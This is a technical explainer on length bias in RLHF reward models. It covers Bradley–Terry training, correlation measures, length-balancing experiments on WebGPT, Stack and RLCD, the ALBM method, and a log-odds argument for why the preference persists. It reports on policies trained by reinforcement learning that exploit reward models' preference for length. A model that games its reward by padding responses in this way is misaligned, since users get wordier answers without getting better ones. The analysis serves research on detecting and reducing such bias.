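# Why reward models still favor longer responses after training on length-balanced preference data

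## Reward models, preference pairs and the preference for length

A reward model is a neural network that estimates, as a single number, how good people would find a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use one when nobody can write down a formula for quality. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human judgments of responses, train a reward model to reproduce those judgments, and then train a language model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They can also leave the policy unchanged, sample N responses to a prompt, and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. In both cases the reward model replaces the human judge, so its errors affect the text that users see.

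A common error in reward models is to favor longer responses. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 language-model outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose with output length. A popular remedy is to edit the training data until length no longer predicts which response people preferred. In some experiments, the reward model still scores longer responses higher after this change, a tendency called residual length reliance.

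### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response attributes the color to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

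A preference label means only that the chosen response is better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A person doesn't always do the labeling. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used three datasets whose labels have different origins. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site decided which answer counted as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the labels followed from its instructions, which might, for instance, ask for an unhelpful answer.

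To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r is

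P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose a reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the actual choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5.

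That last property matters for measuring length preference because it lets a reward model add any amount to its scores for one prompt, and a different amount for the next, without changing its predictions on the training pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) describe this in *Poolwise* as an offset that the training objective leaves unconstrained. The offset doesn't affect best-of-N selection either, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

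### How length enters the data

The Rayleigh answer has 23 words and the vague one 19. That difference is not meaningful in one pair, but over thousands of pairs the chosen response is longer somewhat more often than not. Length-heuristic accuracy measures this tendency as the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response, where 50 percent is no better than chance. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7 percent on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen response was longer in 58 percent of the pairs in a split of Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

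These averages include many pairs of nearly equal length. *BA-DPO* (2026) separates out the pairs with large length differences in MultiPref, a corpus of individual human judgments. Excluding ties, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7 percent of judgments, and the longer response won 73 percent of those. So the preference for longer responses can be mild on average but strong among pairs whose lengths clearly differ.

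Other datasets show little difference in average length between chosen and rejected responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, chosen responses average 443.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones average 441.3. But equal means don't guarantee a length-heuristic accuracy of 50 percent, because a few very long rejected responses can offset many chosen responses that are each slightly longer than their partners.

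Part of the preference for length may be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues concede in the 2025 version of their paper that people often favor more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long ones. They leave open whether length and human preference should be uncorrelated.

### Two ways to correlate length with score

Researchers usually measure a reward model's preference for length with a Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They compute it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The pooled length correlation is the correlation between length and score across all responses to all prompts. The within-prompt length correlation is the average, over prompts, of the correlation between length and score among each prompt's responses. Singhal and colleagues used the within-prompt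 version, with eight sampled responses per prompt.

The pooled and within-prompt figures can differ because prompts vary in both the typical length of their answers and the general level of their scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. The within-prompt figure reflects only differences between answers to the same prompt, while the pooled figure also includes these differences between prompts.

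Pooling answers across prompts can reverse the correlation between length and score. In an invented example, one prompt asks for a capital city and gets answers of 5 and 10 words, which score 3 and 2. Another asks for an essay and gets answers of 400 and 500 words, which score 7 and 6. The shorter answer scores higher for each prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation over all four answers is 0.93.

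Real reward models give considerably higher scores on some prompts than on others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six of them to select the top-scoring 30 percent of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This kept the ranking within each prompt the same but changed 23 to 50 percent of the selection.

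A pooled figure therefore can't substitute for a within-prompt one. *PIKA* (2025) analyzes 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31, and treats length as a minor influence. In the same data, the longest of the five candidates was the preferred one for 30.8 percent of prompts, about 1.5 times the 20 percent expected by chance. This within-prompt figure bears more directly on how the reward model ranks competing answers.

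Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward can be far larger than the length imbalance in the data would suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured 0.72 for an ordinary reward model trained on WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) calls this an amplification of a mild imbalance. That description fits, but a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply. A score that depended on length alone would correlate perfectly with it, even if the slope were just large enough to give the longer response a 55.7 percent chance of winning. A high correlation may therefore mean that the model rewards length heavily, or only that little else affects the score.

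### Editing the training pairs

If imbalance in the preference pairs causes the length bias, the obvious fix is to edit the pairs. Other methods leave the pairs unchanged and correct the scores. There are three kinds of edits to the pairs.

Singhal and colleagues balanced preference data by discarding pairs. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens. At each step, they compared the pairs where the chosen response was longer with those where it was shorter, and removed pairs from the larger group. For example, if the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, balancing discards 100 of the 300. Once this is done for every length difference, the longer response is chosen exactly as often as the shorter one. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) still uses length-balanced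 sampling, combined with a penalty on length in the training loss.

"Truncation" can mean cutting responses off at a maximum length. Shen and colleagues did this at 512 tokens when preparing their language model, for practical reasons rather than to reduce length bias. The word can also mean removing preference pairs from the dataset, which changes the comparisons a reward model learns from but leaves the remaining responses whole. The "confidence-based truncation" of Singhal and colleagues is of this second kind. They trained a reward model, recorded the margin by which it scored the chosen response above the rejected one in each training pair, and trained a new reward model on roughly half of the pairs, those with low margins.

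Augmentation adds new pairs to the preference data. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the chosen response answers the prompt and the rejected response comes from a different prompt, so relevance determines the label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one property, such as wordiness, and added pairs with the exaggerated version marked as rejected.

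### The puzzle and the claims inside it

On a perfectly balanced dataset, length-heuristic accuracy is 50 percent at every size of length gap. If a score depended only on length and put the longer response one point ahead, the loss would be 0.31 on half of the pairs and 1.31 on the other half, an average of 0.81. Equal scores would give a lower loss, 0.69 on every pair. Training ought therefore to flatten the slope of the score against length to zero if length were the only influence on the score. Yet on one of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, the within-prompt correlation between score and length stayed high, even though length no longer predicted the label.

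"The reward model prefers longer responses" can mean three things, and the answer depends on which of them is true. The weakest claim is that longer responses in some collection tend to have higher scores. A stronger claim is that the score responds to length itself, so that adding words to a response would raise its score even if everything else about it stayed the same. The third claim is that the score responds to length-correlated features, such as detail, number of items or structure. In that case, a reward model could give no weight to the number of words and still produce a high correlation between score and length. It would score the Rayleigh answer above the vague one because the Rayleigh answer names a mechanism, which takes more words.

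There are many such features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text separately from characters, and a longer text has room for more of each. These features also correlate with the label themselves. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used list-style formatting, it was the chosen response 65.5 percent of the time.

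Correlation alone can't distinguish these possibilities. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which studies human judges rather than reward models, is an extreme case. It paired outputs generated at different levels of quality, and the longer output was also the better one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the pairs couldn't show whether a judge was rewarding quality or length. *JudgmentBench* then generated new outputs to reverse which side was longer and had returning judges compare again, though regenerating an output to reach a word count may also change its quality.

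The corresponding tool for reward models is the counterfactual pair, a response and a rewrite of it that aims to change only one property. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a language model to write the altered version, then have it reverse the change in a second rewrite, so that the same model has rewritten both responses in the pair. Keeping everything else fixed is still hard. In their sample pair for length, the shorter response is a single sentence saying that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Because it has more detail as well as more words, a reward model that scored it higher might be responding to either.

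*One Bias After Another* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using grade-school mathematics, where a writer can shorten or pad a solution and keep the answer correct. Its standard allows scores to vary with length, as long as wordiness alone does not lift an incorrect response above a correct one. Some recent reward models err in the opposite direction on this test, penalizing longer solutions.

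The same distinction applies to remedies that estimate how strongly a score depends on a feature such as length and subtract that part. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the subtraction removes a statistical association in one particular collection of responses, not the feature's causal contribution. A reward model's scores can therefore show no association with length on the responses a developer checked but show one again on the responses a policy later writes.

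## What length balancing did in experiments

Singhal and colleagues tested length balancing on three datasets in 2023. On two, the correlation between response length and reward score fell to slightly below zero, but on the third, RLCD, it barely changed. Although the models were small by current standards, the RLCD result is still the clearest published case of a reward model favoring longer responses after balancing.

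### The 2023 experiments

All the main reward models started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. WebGPT, the dataset with human labels, supplied about 18,000 training pairs and 1,600 test pairs, with responses averaging 169 tokens. Stack, whose labels come from upvotes, supplied 100,000 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs, with responses averaging 236 tokens.

RLCD, where the language model's instructions decide the label, supplied 40,000 training pairs from multi-turn conversations. Its responses average only 45 tokens.

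For each dataset, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on all of the pairs and a balanced one on the pairs that remained after balancing in steps of 10 tokens. They stopped training when accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, no longer rose, usually after one or two passes through the data. They measured length preference with the within-prompt length correlation. They also tried two other edits to the training data, confidence-based truncation and random pairing.

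| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Confidence-based truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

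Balancing worked most clearly on Stack. The reward model stopped favoring longer responses and still ranked 61.9 percent of held-out pairs correctly, so it must have learned something other than length. Singhal and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

The WebGPT result is harder to interpret. The length correlation may have disappeared because the reward model learned to judge answers without using length, or because it learned very little. Random scores would also have a length correlation of zero, and the balanced WebGPT model's accuracy was only 52.6 percent, about two standard errors above the 50 percent expected by chance (with 1,600 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points). Always picking the longer response gives a higher accuracy on this dataset, 55.7 percent.

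On RLCD, the reward model trained on length-balanced data was right on 73.1 percent of pairs, well above chance, but its scores still rose with length almost as consistently as before balancing.

Balancing lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 8.9 points on WebGPT, 8.1 on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD. Some of the drop could come from having less data. If the longer response wins 63.1 percent of RLCD pairs, balancing has to discard at least 26 percent of them. The same calculation gives at least 19 percent for Stack and 11 percent for WebGPT. But balancing removed the smallest share of pairs from WebGPT, where accuracy fell the most, so the amount of discarded data can't fully explain the drops.

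### Confidence-based truncation and random pairing

Confidence-based truncation keeps only the pairs on which a first reward model had low margins. The researchers suspected that a small set of easy pairs teaches reward models to rely on length. They averaged each pair's margin over several training passes, leaving out the first pass.

The method reduced the correlation from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only slightly on the other two datasets, and it lowered accuracy on all three. On RLCD, it still gave a lower correlation than balancing (0.57 against 0.62) and higher accuracy (77.2 percent against 73.1).

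Random pairing adds pairs in which the chosen response is the one that lost in the prompt's original pair, and the rejected response is one that won for a different prompt. These pairs train the reward model to score a mediocre answer to the prompt above a good answer to another question. The added pairs amounted to 25 percent of the original data, and adding 50 percent gave similar results.

This edit was the only one of the three that lowered the length correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy on any. Singhal and colleagues note that it doesn't target length, but it may still work against length indirectly. Winning responses tend to be longer than losing ones, so in the added pairs the longer response should more often be the rejected one. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of teaching the model about relevance.

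### Policies trained against the edited reward models

The researchers then trained policies against these reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They compared the policies by simulated preference, in which a panel of 12 annotators, built by prompting OpenAI models, chose between outputs on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The percentages below show how often the panel preferred a policy's output to that of the baseline, the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The baseline scores 50 percent by definition.

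| Policy | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT preferred | Stack tokens | Stack preferred | RLCD tokens | RLCD preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Ordinary reward model | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Length-balanced | failed | failed | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |
| Confidence-based truncation | 141 | 44% | 244 | 44% | 97 | 50% |
| Random pairing added | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58% | 112 | 44% |

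Singhal and colleagues left the entry for length-balanced WebGPT data blank. Elsewhere they use a blank for runs in which the reward didn't rise during training, and Lamparth and colleagues interpret this blank the same way. Such a failure would be consistent with a reward model that was barely better than chance.

On Stack, the balanced reward model produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than before training, 148 tokens against 203, and the panel preferred them. The researchers' 256-token cap on outputs may have helped, because a policy that writes 148 tokens can usually finish its answer before reaching the cap. The ordinary policy's answers averaged about 256 tokens, so most of them hit the cap, and some of its printed samples break off mid-sentence.

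On RLCD, the policy trained with the length-balanced reward model still wrote longer answers than the starting model, 82 tokens against 59. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model reached 94 tokens, so balancing cut the growth by about a third, from 35 tokens to 23. The correlation between reward and length fell by only 0.05. These results are compatible, since balancing may have reduced the reward for each extra token while reward still rose with length almost as consistently.

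In other rows, too, the correlation poorly predicts the length of a policy's answers. Confidence-based truncation left the WebGPT correlation at 0.67, yet the policy's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 141. Random pairing lowered the RLCD correlation to 0.43, the lowest of any reward model on that dataset, yet the policy wrote the longest answers, at 112 tokens.

The panel preferred the balanced RLCD policy less often than the ordinary one. Lamparth and colleagues argue that balancing can't have overcorrected for length, since the score's reliance on length hardly fell. In their view, either balancing removed something informative from the score, or the policy exploited some other feature that the reward model wrongly favors. Nobody measured the other features of the policy's answers, so the experiment can't show which happened.

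### A replication on WebGPT

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the WebGPT experiment with Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. They balanced the pairs in the same 10-token steps. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and accuracy fell from 62.2 to 59.1 percent.

The 0.51 is a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, while the earlier 0.72 is an average of within-prompt Pearson correlations, so the two aren't comparable. The accuracy figures are easier to compare. Balancing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points in 2023 but only 3.2 here, where the balanced reward model stayed well above chance. This settles most of the doubt about the earlier WebGPT result, because it shows that a reward model can lose its preference for length on this dataset and still predict human choices about as well as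 reward models usually do there.

This time the policy also trained successfully. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model and 261 for the policy trained against the unbalanced reward model. GPT-4o judged its answers better than the unbalanced policy's in 25 percent of comparisons, worse in 45 percent and tied in the rest. The starting model did worse against the unbalanced policy, winning 16 percent and losing 50 percent, so training against the balanced reward model appears to have improved the answers. But the balanced policy's answers were less than half as long as the unbalanced policy's, and a judge that favors length would rate them lower because of that.

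Bu and colleagues argue that balancing suppresses length for all prompts, including those where people want a long answer. They divide prompts into length-sensitive ones, where they expect people to want detail (such as requests to "explain to me like I'm five"), and length-neutral ones (such as a question about what makes garlic spicy). Balancing reduced the reward model's failure rate on length-neutral data from 64 to 37 percent but raised it on length-sensitive data from 19 to 44 percent.

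The appendix shows that this division doesn't depend on the prompts. A pair is length-neutral if its chosen response is shorter than its rejected one, and length-sensitive otherwise. The rise in failures on length-sensitive data is therefore partly a result of how the pairs are divided. Suppose the longer response wins in 60 of 100 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response makes no errors on those 60 and gets the other 40 wrong. Flipping a coin for each pair averages 30 errors on the 60 and 20 on the 40. Replacing the rule with the coin raises failures on length-sensitive pairs from 0 to 50 percent, even though flipping a coin doesn't favor shorter responses. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to have the same effect.

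The fall in overall accuracy depends on the mix of test pairs, so it is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. The unbalanced model's accuracy and failure rates imply that about 59 percent of the test pairs were length-sensitive, so a preference for length raises accuracy on this test. If length-sensitive pairs and the rest counted equally, as they would in a test set where the longer response wins half the time, the balanced reward model would score slightly higher than the unbalanced one, at 59.2 percent against 58.2.

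The extra accuracy on the original test set is useful if people wanted longer answers, because a reward model that ignores length would then misjudge their preferences. But people may have chosen longer answers because the answers looked more thorough than they were, in which case losing that accuracy doesn't matter. The labels alone don't show which reason people had.

### Adaptive length bias mitigation

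Bu and colleagues propose adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), a reward model that gives length a different weight for each prompt. ALBM changes how the network computes its score without changing the training pairs.

An ordinary reward model has one output layer, or head, on top of a language model. ALBM has three. A quality head gives the response a score q(x, y), a length head gives it a score l(x, y), and a prompt analyzer reads only the prompt and outputs a weight p(x). The final reward is

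r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y).

If p(x) is near zero, length has little effect on the reward for that prompt. If it is large, longer responses gain a lot.

This formula does not force the quality head to ignore length, so training adds three terms to the Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward. The first applies the same loss to the quality and length heads separately, so that both learn to predict the labels. The second penalizes any correlation between token count and the quality score, and rewards correlation between token count and the length score. The third pushes the weights of the two heads to be orthogonal, so that they draw on different directions in the network's internal representation. The extra heads add 0.75 percent to the time the network takes to score a response.

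The WebGPT comparison also includes ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate heads for quality and length, then discards the length head. The two error columns separate errors by which response won.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Length correlation | Errors, chosen at least as long | Errors, chosen shorter | Policy length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
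| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The error rates can also be used to estimate how often each reward model picks the longer response. People picked it in about 59 percent of the test pairs. The unbalanced reward model exaggerated this tendency, picking it in about 74 percent. Balancing removed the tendency, bringing the rate to about 48 percent, and ALBM roughly reproduced it, at about 60 percent.

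ALBM therefore still tends to favor longer responses within a pair, although its overall length correlation is almost exactly zero. Both the reported figure and the batch-wide penalty in ALBM's training loss appear to use pooled correlations, which can hide such a preference.

Bu and colleagues tested whether ALBM adapts to context, using questions from four online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, measured each reward model's accuracy, then did the reverse and measured it again. A large gap between the two accuracies means that length strongly influences the model's judgment. On every forum, the gap was large for the unbalanced reward model and small for ODIN. ALBM's gap varied between forums and tended to be larger where length correlated more strongly with human ratings.

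ALBM's policy did better than the balanced one when GPT-4o was the judge. It won 37 percent of comparisons with the unbalanced policy and lost 28 percent, with somewhat shorter answers, but this result comes from a single run. The gains in reward-model accuracy are also less general than the WebGPT result suggests. ALBM beat balancing in all five reported combinations of dataset and base model, but it beat the unbalanced reward model in only two.

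### Results on other models and datasets

The same paper includes balancing results for two other base models, apparently trained on WebGPT, and for two other datasets, Stack and RM-static. RM-static is a large subset of Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset and base model | Accuracy, unbalanced | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, unbalanced | Correlation, balanced |
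|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| WebGPT, Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Stack, Vicuna-7B | 60.7% | 54.2% | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| RM-static, Vicuna-7B | 63.4% | 63.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Together with the 2023 experiments, this makes eight comparisons. In five, the correlation after balancing is between −0.13 and −0.04. With Llama-3-8B it is slightly positive. A substantial preference for length remains only on RLCD and RM-static. Reward models can therefore still favor longer responses after balancing, but this was not typical in these experiments.

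The RM-static result has two possible readings. Bu and colleagues describe Stack and RM-static as out-of-distribution datasets, which suggests that they trained the reward models on WebGPT and only tested them on the other two. If so, the 0.32 on RM-static means that a reward model can learn to ignore length on balanced WebGPT answers and still favor longer responses in dialogue. It doesn't mean that balancing RM-static itself would fail. If they instead trained on RM-static, the result is a second case like RLCD. Their description makes the first reading more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

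The size of a reward model's original length preference does not reliably predict how much remains after balancing. The ordinary WebGPT reward model had the highest length correlation in the 2023 experiments, 0.72, and balancing eliminated it. Llama-3-8B had a lower correlation than Vicuna-7B before balancing but a higher one after it, so the remaining preference depends on the base model as well as the data.

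Reward models don't always favor longer responses to begin with. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, without length balancing, and measured a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer. Training a policy against that reward model didn't make the policy's answers longer. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length in preliminary experiments, before any correction.

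### Newer reward models

The closest experiment on more recent reward models is by Wang and colleagues (2026), who reweighted the training pairs instead of discarding some. They used Gemma 2 9B and Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a collection of about 74,500 pairs. They gave less weight to pairs whose chosen response was longer than the rejected one by more than the average amount, and more weight to pairs whose chosen response was relatively short. Pairs with extreme length differences kept their normal weight.

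Researchers tested reward models with and without reweighting on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes a short version of each response, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown. On its Easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on its Hard pairs, the incorrect one does. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The ordinary reward model scored 87.6 percent on Easy and 42.0 percent on Hard. After reweighting, it scored 46.3 percent on Easy and 72.0 percent on Hard. It now favored the less elaborate style, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 9.4 points.

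This experiment did not test balancing, which stops when longer and shorter responses win equally often. Wang and colleagues instead set the strength of their weights to match those of another method they were studying. They describe the experiment as a probe rather than a tuned remedy, and it was a single run. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer reward models have a preference for long answers that no change in the length of training responses can shift. The weights also did not account for formatting, yet the reversal occurred on a benchmark where length and formatting vary together.

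*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* uses a weaker form of balancing. It sorts pairs into only two groups, by whether the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, and then samples the groups more evenly. A temperature setting controls how even the split becomes. At a temperature of 1, a 60–40 split becomes 55–45, and higher values bring it closer to 50–50. Even with an exact 50–50 split, the size of the length gap could still predict the label. For example, the chosen response could be 200 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 10 tokens shorter in the rest.

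### What sets RLCD apart

RLCD differs from WebGPT and Stack in several ways at once, and no experiment has separated them.

The most obvious difference between WebGPT and RLCD is in the labels. A person choosing between two WebGPT answers may be weighing small differences, and another person might choose the other answer. RLCD deliberately uses instructions to make the two responses differ. An instruction to be unhelpful can make answers vaguer, less complete and less relevant across thousands of pairs. That would make the labels easier to predict, which fits the ordinary reward model's accuracy of 80 percent on RLCD, against 61.5 percent on WebGPT. It would also leave the reward model plenty to learn after balancing, including some properties, such as completeness, that usually take more words.

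RLCD also started with the largest imbalance, and its responses are very short. Balancing in steps of 10 tokens treats length gaps of 11 and 19 tokens, for example, as the same. That 8-token difference is about 3 percent of an average Stack response but 18 percent of an average RLCD response. If the gaps within each step tend to be larger when the longer response wins, some imbalance remains, and it matters more when responses are short. Balancing RLCD again in steps of one or two tokens would show whether this accounts for any of the remainder.

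The type of conversation may matter too. RLCD's instructions come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which is also the source of RM-static, the other dataset with a large correlation after balancing. People labeled RM-static, so if its remaining correlation has the same cause as RLCD's, synthetic labels can't fully explain it. When people ask for help in a dialogue, better answers may simply tend to contain more. Collecting human labels for the existing RLCD responses, then balancing those pairs, would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the conversations.

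## What balancing removes from the training signal and what it leaves

If better answers in a dialogue tend to contain more detail and more list items, length balancing leaves that tendency in the data. Balancing randomly discards some of the comparisons that the longer response won, so the longer winning responses that remain have, on average, as much detail and as many list items as before. A reward model trained on these comparisons can still learn to reward detail and list items, which can lead it to favor longer responses.

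### The log-odds identity

In a pair of responses, d is the difference in length and x is every other difference, such as detail, number of items or correctness. Among pairs with the same d, the odds that the longer response wins are its wins divided by its losses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their scores. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore has score differences that match the log-odds in the data.

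Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into two parts:

ln [P(win | x, d) / P(loss | x, d)] = ln [P(win | d) / P(loss | d)] + ln [P(x | win, d) / P(x | loss, d)],

where "win" means that the longer response won. The first term on the right is the evidence from length alone. The last term compares how common the differences x are among wins and among losses, and it holds the evidence from everything else.

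Balancing makes wins and losses equal, which brings the length term to ln 1 = 0. Because it discards wins at random, the remaining wins have the same mix of other features, and the last term doesn't change. Therefore

log-odds after balancing = log-odds before balancing − log-odds from length alone.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the general rule for logistic regression, which has the same loss as the Bradley–Terry model. If sampling keeps positive and negative examples at different rates, the log-odds shift by the logarithm of the ratio between those rates. This also holds when the rates depend on an example's features, as in length balancing, where they depend on the length gap.

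The identity holds only if pairs are discarded at random. Confidence-based truncation selects pairs partly by their content, so it can change the evidence from any feature. The identity is also only approximate with 10-token steps, because some length imbalance can remain within each step.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs with a length gap of 20 tokens, the longer response wins 600 times. It has more list items than the shorter response in 480 of those wins and in 160 of the 400 losses, and fewer in all the other pairs. Balancing discards 200 of the 600 wins at random, which keeps about two-thirds of the wins where the longer response has more list items and about two-thirds of the wins where it has fewer.

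| Longer response has | Wins before | Losses before | Win rate before | Wins after | Losses after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More items | 480 | 160 | 75% | 320 | 160 | 66.7% |
| Fewer items | 120 | 240 | 33.3% | 80 | 240 | 25% |
| Either | 600 | 400 | 60% | 400 | 400 | 50% |

After balancing, length alone no longer predicts which response wins, but length and item count together still do. When the longer response has more items, its odds of winning fall from 3 to 2, and when it has fewer, they fall from 1/2 to 1/3. In both cases the log-odds fall by ln 1.5, which is exactly the log-odds from length alone in the original pairs.

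Balancing doesn't change the evidence from item count. Having more items rather than fewer multiplies the longer response's odds of winning by 6 both before balancing (from 1/2 to 3) and after (from 1/3 to 2).

Balancing can turn a reward model's bonus for length into a penalty. Suppose the difference between the model's scores for two responses is the sum of a contribution from length and one from item count. To fit the original pairs, the model must assign a bonus of 0.20 to the longer response and 0.90 to the response with more items. To fit the balanced pairs, it must assign the same 0.90 for items but a penalty of 0.20 to the longer response.

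The penalty arises because the longer response in these pairs usually has more items. Its advantage of ln 1.5, or 0.41, comes partly from length and partly from the items, but balancing subtracts all of it from length's contribution. On a counterfactual pair that differs in length but not in item count, the fully fitted model would give the shorter response a 55 percent chance of winning. It would penalize padding but still reward a longer response for the items in it.

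### No net preference on the balanced pairs

These two effects offset each other on the pairs the model learned from. At the lowest possible loss, no small change to the model can reduce the loss further, so the derivative with respect to each adjustable weight is zero. For a weight on length, the Bradley–Terry loss gives the first-order condition

Σ d_i (w_i − p_i) = 0.

The sum runs over all pairs. For pair i, d_i is the length gap, w_i is 1 if the longer response won and 0 if it lost, and p_i is the reward model's predicted probability that the longer response wins. If every gap is 20 tokens, the average predicted probability must equal the actual win rate, which balancing has set to 50 percent. The example meets this condition, since 480 × 2/3 + 320 × 1/4 = 400, half of the 800 pairs. If gaps vary, the condition constrains only an average weighted by gap, but a model that matches the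 true log-odds still has an average predicted probability of 50 percent at every gap.

A fully fitted reward model therefore has no net length preference on the balanced set, in the sense that it gives the longer response an average 50 percent chance of being preferred. Fithian and Hastie point out that logistic regression gets probabilities right on average, but this doesn't mean it gets log-odds right on average. It also doesn't mean the model ranks the longer response first half of the time. In the example, the model scores the longer response higher in the 60 percent of balanced pairs where that response has more items. The average is still 50 percent because the model is more confident in the other 40 percent, where it gives the shorter response a 75 percent chance.

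This matters for best-of-N selection, which depends only on which score is highest. With two candidates like those in the balanced pairs, it would choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. The within-prompt correlation between length and score would average 0.2, because with two responses per prompt it is 1 when the longer one scores higher and −1 when it scores lower. A reward model can therefore show a small positive length correlation even when the data is perfectly balanced and the model fits it exactly.

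### Two ways the preference returns

A reward model may learn to reward items without learning the penalty on length. In the balanced pairs, the response with more items wins 560 times out of 800, or 70 percent. A model that uses only item count would give the longer response a 70 percent chance of winning when it has more items and a 30 percent chance when it has fewer. The longer response has more items in 60 percent of the pairs, so its average chance would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent. The model would therefore slightly favor longer responses even on the balanced pairs.

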